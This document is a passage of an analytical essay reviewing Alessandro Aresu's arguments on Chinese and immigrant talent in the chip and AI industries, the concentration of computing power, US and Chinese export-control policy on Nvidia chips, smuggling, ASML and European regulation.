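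Aresu says there are many others like them and adds two companies, ATI and Lam Research. Immigrants from Hong Kong founded ATI in Canada, and AMD later bought it to get into graphics chips. David Lam founded Lam Research, which makes etching machines for chip factories. He was born in mainland China and lived in Vietnam and Hong Kong before studying in Toronto and at MIT. Aresu's examples are good evidence that immigrants built much of the industry, but they are weaker evidence about his question, which concerns mainland China, because most of these people came from elsewhere.

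When Chang left for Taiwan, the United States lost an executive, but the company he founded there became the supplier on which Nvidia, AMD and Apple came to rely. An engineer who returns to Shanghai or Beijing, by contrast, may strengthen a company that Washington is trying to hold back. A count of "Asian talent" therefore doesn't show whether these moves across the Pacific help or harm American power.

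Fei-Fei Li is Aresu's best mainland example. She started ImageNet, the picture archive behind the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. In *Fei-Fei Li. IA*, Aresu (2024) tells her story through her high-school mathematics teacher, Robert Sabella. Li grew up in Chengdu and at fifteen moved with her parents to Parsippany, New Jersey. She had been top of her class in China but could barely express herself in English. Sabella spent hours working on geometry with her, encouraged her to apply to Princeton, where she was accepted, and later lent her family money to open a small laundry. When she considered a job at the consultancy McKinsey to end the family's money troubles, her mother told her not to give up science.

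For his book, Aresu read every issue of the science-fiction fanzine that Sabella wrote for a handful of readers. In one of the last issues, Sabella sarcastically agreed that America should close its borders, asking who needs people who enrich its society and economy. Aresu concludes that Sabella is part of the story of artificial intelligence, though he died of cancer in 2011, the year before the ImageNet breakthrough.

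It's the most moving thing Aresu has written about the subject, and it makes his magnet metaphor seem a little odd. The metaphor suits people who choose where to go, but Li came with her parents, Su came as a small child, and Huang's family sent him to an uncle at nine. No company or laboratory recruited them. America let families in and had teachers like Sabella, so a government that wanted more people like them would have to look at family immigration and schools as well as visas for researchers.

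Aresu explains what attracts talent differently when he talks about Europe. He told Reda that Europe can't be a magnet for talent because it doesn't have enough competitive companies, however good its universities are. He makes the same connection in the 2024 book, where he writes that SpaceX and Tesla are consistently among American engineering students' favourite employers. If companies attract engineers, China should keep more of its own as its companies improve, whatever Washington does about visas. By Aresu's figures, the car and battery maker BYD already employs more than 110,000 people in research and development.

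### Zhilin Yang goes home

Aresu supplied the best counter-example himself in 2026, in *Zhilin Yang, who is the Chinese drummer and creator of Kimi*. Yang, born in 1992, runs Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. He followed a path that Aresu describes as well defined. He studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, worked at Meta AI and Google Brain, and then returned to China to start a company. Yang and his colleagues, amateur musicians and Pink Floyd fans, founded Moonshot in 2023 and named it in honour of *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which turned fifty that year.

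Caixin Global (2026) reports that Yang Zhilin was leaning towards the humanities until his high school in Guangdong picked him for its programming-olympiad class, and that he began at Tsinghua in thermodynamics. He now owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a record for a model that anyone can download. NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?* puts the company's valuation at $50 billion and contrasts Yang with the many Chinese engineers who still move to the Bay Area.

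Yang chose to come to America at the stage of life when companies and universities compete for people, so he fits the magnet theory better than Huang does. But he also chose to leave. He still has some contact with the American industry, and in March 2026 he gave a keynote at Nvidia's main conference. Fortune (2026) reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its top products on an earlier Kimi model. An American company has thus benefited somewhat from the work of a researcher who trained in America and left.

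Yang's education explains only part of what Moonshot has done, and a strong Chinese model is an uncertain measure of Chinese talent. The company has also had money from Alibaba, the venture capital firm HongShan and public investors. American laboratories also complain about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic considers distillation legitimate in general, but not when a competitor uses it to acquire powerful capabilities cheaply.

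Yang praises China's schools and universities and credits decades of steady investment in education, from primary school to the doctorate. Aresu finds the praise understandable from someone who has to deal with the Communist Party's leaders, including Premier Li Qiang, but he basically agrees with it. He expects the talent available to Chinese start-ups to produce "surprises".

To show how many Chinese researchers work in America, Aresu suggests that readers visit the website of Catalyst, a research group at Carnegie Mellon, and count the members born in China. This is a poor method because university pages rarely give a birthplace. Most readers would end up guessing from names, and they couldn't tell from a name whether somebody was born in Shenzhen, Taipei or California.

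In a better count from 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, looked up a hundred leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American universities or companies in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, so there had been no exodus, even after six years of sanctions and suspicion. But they already had careers in America in 2019, and many presumably had homes and children there, so their staying is weak evidence of what a twenty-two-year-old in Beijing will decide now.

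A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution is more useful for that. They traced the careers of about two hundred researchers credited on papers by DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. DeepSeek is one company and may prefer to hire at home. Still, its researchers built models that worried Silicon Valley, and most of them had not spent time in America as Yang did in Pittsburgh.

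The two counts suggest that Aresu was right to worry about the flow of talent, but that departures don't capture the damage. America keeps most of its established researchers, but it may be losing people who never apply because they can now get a good education and an interesting job in China. The pool they come from is large. Perulli, reviewing Aresu's 2022 book, gives a projection of 77,000 Chinese doctorates a year in science, technology and mathematics by 2025, against 40,000 American ones.

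### What the founders' stories leave out

Perulli reads the 2024 book as a story of Chinese people, first Chang and a generation later Huang, who go to America to make their fortunes and found empires. Many of the book's other stories also end happily, fulfilling what he calls the American dream of brilliant immigrants. He links the founders' devotion to profit with "Asiatic modes of production" (translated), and recalls that Nietzsche saw the Chinese as the model of obedience without citizenship. He suggests that this produces entrepreneurs who are ready to rule as servants.

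The claim about emigrants is a fair summary of the book's appeal, but the claim about national character is much less convincing. TSMC serves its customers because any foundry that competed with its customers would lose them, whatever country it was in. Chang also founded TSMC in Taiwan, not America, at the invitation of Taiwan's government and largely with its money.

A biography of Chang can easily leave out the Taiwanese government's role. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economic department, notes that ITRI had already created another chipmaker, UMC, in 1980, five years before Chang arrived. When TSMC started, the Taiwanese state took 48.3% of it and the Dutch electronics company Philips took 27.6%. The state's large stake complicates Perulli's portrait of Chang as a hero of capitalism.

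The technology had also crossed the Pacific before Chang did. Taiwan licensed it from RCA, an American company that was preparing to leave the chip business, and sent 40 to 50 people to learn how to use it. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War* calls them "knowledge-seeking ambassadors". The interviewee doubts that officials at the time understood semiconductors very well, and credits them mainly with trusting experts who had come back from abroad, including Chang. On this account, the policy was less farsighted than it looks in hindsight, and Chang was one important recruit to a programme that was already running. Nothing in the account suggests, though, that somebody else would have thought of a pure foundry.

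Factory workers are the other omission, and Aresu knows it. He spoke to Reda about the millions who work for Foxconn and similar companies, and in *Jensenmania* he complains that Europeans underestimate East Asia's workers as well as its researchers and entrepreneurs. But he illustrates this with executives. One is Huang, and another is Jeff Williams, who was a senior executive at Apple and a guest of honour at the anniversaries of both TSMC and Foxconn, and whom Aresu presents as someone nobody has heard of.

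In the 2023 paper, Aresu tells his readers to stop what they are doing and read Cheng Ting-Fang and Lauly Li, two Taiwanese reporters at *Nikkei Asia* whose work he ranks with the best war journalism of the twentieth century. His favourite among their articles is about Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips. To find out what American sanctions could cut off, hundreds of people at the company spent two years tracing the origin of everything it used, down to the lenses, screws, nuts and bearings in its machines. They then did the same for its suppliers and their suppliers. Aresu thinks the US Commerce Department could have designed its 2022 export controls from this reporting, without any classified information.

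## The claim that concentrated computing power is a geopolitical fact

The American export controls of 2022 rest on the assumption that a government can slow another country's AI by denying it chips. Aresu shares much of this assumption, and he gave his fullest argument for it in his 2024 conversation with Reda. In his view, who owns computing power and where its chips are made affect what states can do to each other. "Geopolitical fact" is a summary of this view, not a phrase he uses in the conversation.

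### The argument

Aresu lists the ingredients of AI as algorithms, data, researchers, capital, computing infrastructure and data centres. He thinks computing infrastructure explains most of the recent acceleration. In his view, the industry consists of factories, cooling systems, copper and steel, and the public's biggest misunderstanding is to picture it as groups of people working magic in San Francisco offices.

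More powerful infrastructure takes more capital, so control moves to the firms with the most capital, and the concentration then, in Aresu's words, "feeds itself" (translated). He doesn't explain how, but presumably firms with more compute build better products, which bring in the money for still more compute. Venture capital funds, which traditionally paid for Silicon Valley's start-ups, often can't afford this infrastructure any more. Aresu's examples of the firms gaining control are Google, which owns DeepMind, and Microsoft, which he describes as the effective owner of OpenAI.

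The result is an oligopoly of competing American firms and a separate, smaller Chinese one. Both need chip factories, data centres and the hundreds of companies that supply them. Only some states have those companies, and governments have armies and aims of their own. One government can therefore deny another something it needs, which turns a question about industrial costs into one about national security.

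### How much of the progress comes from compute

Aresu aptly calls the "scaling law" an investment hypothesis. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next word of a text. The error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. A company can plan around such a regular curve, but only if it can keep multiplying its budget.

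Algorithms improved over the same period, so the curve alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, and that growth in compute contributed even more to progress. This finding supports Aresu's claim much more directly than Nvidia's sales do. But the data end in 2023, and the two causes are hard to separate because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on expensive computers.

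In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day after investors noticed DeepSeek, whose cheaper training seemed to refute the thesis. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, on about two thousand Nvidia chips, at $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. A firm with ten times the compute can also adopt a cheaper method and benefit from it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

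Aresu endorses the thesis only "for now", and he allows that progress may stall until somebody invents a successor to the transformer. On the evidence up to 2023 he was right about the main cause, but that doesn't show that whoever has the most compute will stay ahead.

### Measuring the two oligopolies

Nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial one based on 500 machines. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, and universities and governments lost most of the corresponding share. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose what they have, so the five-to-one ratio between the two countries is rough. The International Energy Agency expects the same two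 countries to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' power use up to 2030, according to OKDIARIO.

Pilz and colleagues also found that the hardware cost of the leading machine doubled every year. The largest machine in their dataset, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. These costs fit Aresu's point about capital, as do the fundraising rounds Startmag reported in 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion, partly from individual investors because venture capital was no longer enough. Mistral, the French company that many Europeans hope will compete with OpenAI, raised $830 million for data centres, less than 1% as much.

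His example of Microsoft no longer fits well, however. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI now also buys compute from Oracle and Amazon. A laboratory that can raise the money for its computing itself doesn't need a single rich parent company.

Some evidence also goes against the self-feeding process. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises grew faster than its total revenue, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company filing. That doesn't mean that use is spreading, since some of the smaller buyers work for the largest ones. Nscale, a British company in which Nvidia has invested, already collaborates with Microsoft and OpenAI.

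Google's own chips are a problem for Nvidia but do little to weaken Aresu's claim. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to use up to a million of them. The deal moved business from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, to Google, which was already one of the largest owners of computing power. TSMC manufactures chips for both companies.

Common measures of China's position in AI disagree. *Geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Making Pharma Industry's interview with Aresu, opens with AI investment in 2024: $109 billion in the United States, $19 billion in Europe and $9.3 billion in China. By these figures, Europe should have the second oligopoly. It doesn't, which suggests that the figures miss much of what the Chinese state and big Chinese companies spend.

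Huawei's progress is the main reason to think that the smaller oligopoly could escape its dependence. Yoon (2025), in *Washington has become a driver of China’s chip self-sufficiency*, argues that without the bans Huawei would have kept ordering chips from TSMC and had little urgency to innovate. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng took China's readiness to do without Nvidia as a sign of confidence. In *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* he pointed to a DeepSeek model trained on a thousand of Huawei's Ascend chips, though that is a small cluster by American standards. But the newspaper editorial *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* puts China's best AI chips 18 to 24 months behind Nvidia's, and Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that in April 2025 Xi Jinping himself acknowledged a shortage of "key core technologies".

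Chinese models seem to have caught up further than Chinese chips. China has a fifth of America's supply of compute, yet the American company behind the coding tool Cursor based one of its top products on a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which suggests that compute doesn't decide everything.

Chinese companies have had American help, some of it unwilling. American laboratories complain that Chinese ones train on their models' outputs, and some Chinese companies reportedly use Nvidia chips that Washington didn't intend them to have. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that China is self-sufficient. But this doesn't support the strong version of Aresu's claim, because Chinese companies have made models worth using even though American firms have most of the compute. Compute may affect how many people and companies can use a model more than it affects how good a country's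 best model is, since every answer takes processing time.

### Two governments and one chip company

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the Biden administration's limits on sales to China. It was still very valuable for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers its users, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The Trump administration blocked it in 2025 anyway. Saari's *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* recounts that Huang lobbied the president in person, arguing that America gains when China depends on American designs, and that they met in early July. Nvidia had its licences by August. In return, according to Miller's *Trump wants China addicted to Nvidia*, it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. This is an odd security measure, because the fee doesn't reduce any danger the chip poses in Chinese hands.

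Beijing then put up obstacles of its own, telling regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reports that in September officials announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, and that China's internet regulator banned companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a better chip than the H20, to selected Chinese buyers in return for a 25% cut of the sales. Nvidia's best products remained off limits. Officials hoped to keep China dependent on American technology, but Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, doubted this would work because Beijing was "dead set" on building its own (Michigan Public, 2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had made the same objection to the H20 sales. Nvidia later stopped making the H200 under pressure from both governments, according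 to Startmag. By July 2026, though, China was preparing to let in a limited number for companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. DIGITIMES took this as proof that Chinese developers still rely heavily on CUDA.

Both governments treated Nvidia's chips as a security matter, as Aresu predicted, but neither kept to a policy. He told Conte that Washington's changes of mind come from a conflict between hawks and doves on China, who insult each other, fight on the markets and leak to newspapers. Beijing's hesitation seems to reflect a similar conflict between its companies' needs this year and the state's goals for ten years from now.

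Smuggling shows the limits of the controls more plainly. Press reports allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, resold advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers from 2024, although Singapore's authorities have said they lack evidence of offences, as Gabellini notes. Startmag reports that investigators suspect a Thai company, Obon, of sending servers with Nvidia chips to China, with Alibaba reportedly among the buyers. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* found that about a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had sought to supply blacklisted or military-linked organisations.

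A Chinese company can rent a computer abroad and use it over the internet without smuggling anything. Controls on the sale of goods work badly against this, because the chip never crosses the Chinese border. *L'azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of how Chinese firms got round the limits with a building site in Senawang, Malaysia, about the size of eighty football pitches.

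Stricter enforcement has some effect. In July 2026 Nvidia dropped more than half of its authorised Asian customers. Santucci (2026), in *Nvidia dimezza la lista delle aziende per l'export*, attributes the cuts to illegal supply to China, and Startmag adds that they worsened the shortage of advanced processors there. The controls are meant to cause such a shortage, and its existence means that Chinese buyers hadn't found enough substitutes at home.

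In his 2026 newsletter piece *The challenge over China continues between Anthropic and Nvidia*, Aresu discusses the companies' quarrel over these rules and emphasises how politics shapes their leaders' positions. In May 2025 Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling (Fortune's *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling the H200 to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)).

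Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia wants customers, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Il Sole 24 Ore noted that Anthropic's report on China left out this motive. The two companies are also partners, since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Events have supported Anthropic's position on smuggling, at least, because Nvidia dropped those Asian customers fourteen months after it complained of tall tales.

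### Chinese parts and Dutch machines

China also has leverage. Aresu told Reda that this is the basic difference from the Cold War, because China is the world's manufacturing superpower and the Soviet Union never was. In *Are Apple and Nvidia still Chinese?* (2026) he applies the point to individual suppliers. Lens Technology makes glass for phones, and Innoscience makes gallium nitride power chips, which waste less electricity than silicon ones.

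According to Venugopalan's *Apple’s Supply Chain*, Chinese-owned firms mostly do the lower-value work in Apple's supply chain, while foreign companies, including Japanese ones, own many of the factories in China that make the expensive components. This weakens the idea that Apple and Nvidia are "still Chinese", but less than it seems to, because the lack of a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product. KrASIA's *Inside Huawei’s mission to boost China’s tech prowess* lists circuit boards, batteries, lenses and metal casings among the parts that many governments don't consider strategic but every device needs. Moving the last stage of production elsewhere doesn't remove the dependence either. ITIF's *Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China* (2026) concluded that many investments in the United States by Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean manufacturers leave the most valuable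 links of the chain in China.

Aresu's 2025 book, *La Cina ha vinto* ("China has won"), goes much further than his picture of a smaller Chinese oligopoly. In a review, Giuntini (2026) describes the victory as technological and industrial, won by controlling the key points of advanced manufacturing. He notes that the book also lists China's weaknesses, including its remaining dependence on foreign technology. The claim of victory is compatible with the picture of a smaller oligopoly if the first is about parts and factories and the second is about the most advanced chips, where China has not won.

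The machines that print chips are the clearest case of this concentration. In his piece on ASML's challengers, Aresu recalls Lyncean Technologies, a Californian start-up that offered an alternative to ASML's technology and went bankrupt in 2022. He judges that even the Chinese project Reuters compared to the Manhattan Project is far from real production. In July 2026, though, China launched a home-grown machine of an older type, which prints with deep ultraviolet light. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that a little-known state firm is leading the effort to mass-produce it.

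The older light has a longer wavelength, so a manufacturer must expose the same layer several times to make very fine lines, which is slow and spoils more chips. SMIC has made advanced chips for Huawei this way. The new machine doesn't change Aresu's judgement about the most advanced equipment, but it could protect China from a ban on the next most advanced. American legislators have proposed such restrictions in the Match Act, which the Dutch government opposes. Startmag put China's expected share of ASML's 2026 sales at 20%, so a ban would take customers from ASML just as a Chinese competitor appeared.

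### Antitrust, Europe and the end of the world

Aresu told Reda that the concentration of compute raises two "truly political" questions (translated): the relation between capital and labour, and the role of antitrust in the United States. He mostly describes the labour problem, observing that data centres create jobs during construction but very few afterwards, and says he has no special competence on the future of work. The labour question also concerns the Bangladeshi labourers whom Emont and colleagues saw driving trucks and diggers in Senawang, but Aresu proposes no policy for them.

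On antitrust, Aresu is more definite about whom to read, namely Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and whose work he has followed since his 2020 book. She belongs to the neo-Brandeisian school, named after the judge Louis Brandeis, which holds that very large firms threaten democracy as well as consumers' finances. Its remedies would directly address who owns computing power. Recent court rulings have been discouraging for this approach. In 2025 one federal judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and another rejected the government's case against Meta.

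If national security dominates politics, as Aresu's theory holds, an American president would also have little reason to break up the companies that keep the country ahead of China. China's use of antitrust law against Nvidia shows how easily a government can turn such law into a weapon in a trade dispute.

He expects even less of Europe. He told Reda that it has no room to play a significant role. He also called the "Brussels effect", the idea that companies adopt European rules worldwide to keep access to a large market, a waste of time because Europe's share of the world economy is shrinking. He would rather Europe cut regulation and defend the niches where its firms remain strong, such as industrial gases, chemicals and advanced electronics.

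The argument from market size is too hasty, because a company weighs the cost of obeying a rule against the cost of leaving, and a shrinking market can still be too big to leave. Europe's dependence is a better argument, and Washington demonstrated that dependence in June 2026. Casteels (2026) recalls in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its two most advanced models, and that Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks. Europe's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines didn't prevent the suspension.

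Aresu also says that companies that warn of catastrophe use apocalyptic thinking to distract people from every other problem. In his paraphrase, such a company announces that it alone understands the great danger, and that the world will end unless everybody leaves it free to do as it likes.

The June order is an awkward case for him. Amodei had published an essay on AI policy the day before, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). He was not asking to be left alone, since he wanted the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that Anthropic brought the order on itself. But Amodei had wanted to limit the power to four named risks, and the order shut out foreigners in general. A suspicious reader could still say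 that a company gains from rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

A company's motive for naming a risk doesn't settle whether the risk is real. Beijing also has an interest in the answer. Ray (2026), in *Cina contro Usa sull’AI*, reports that in September 2026 it rejected calls to slow AI down and accused Washington of alarmism, which a country trying to catch up would want to do whether or not the danger was real. Aresu accepts Nvidia's thesis about compute, despite its obvious convenience for the company, because he thinks the history supports it. That is the right test, and claims about catastrophic risk should be judged the same way. Some of those claims also come from people with no product to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, whose Nobel Prize Aresu mentions in the same conversation, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.
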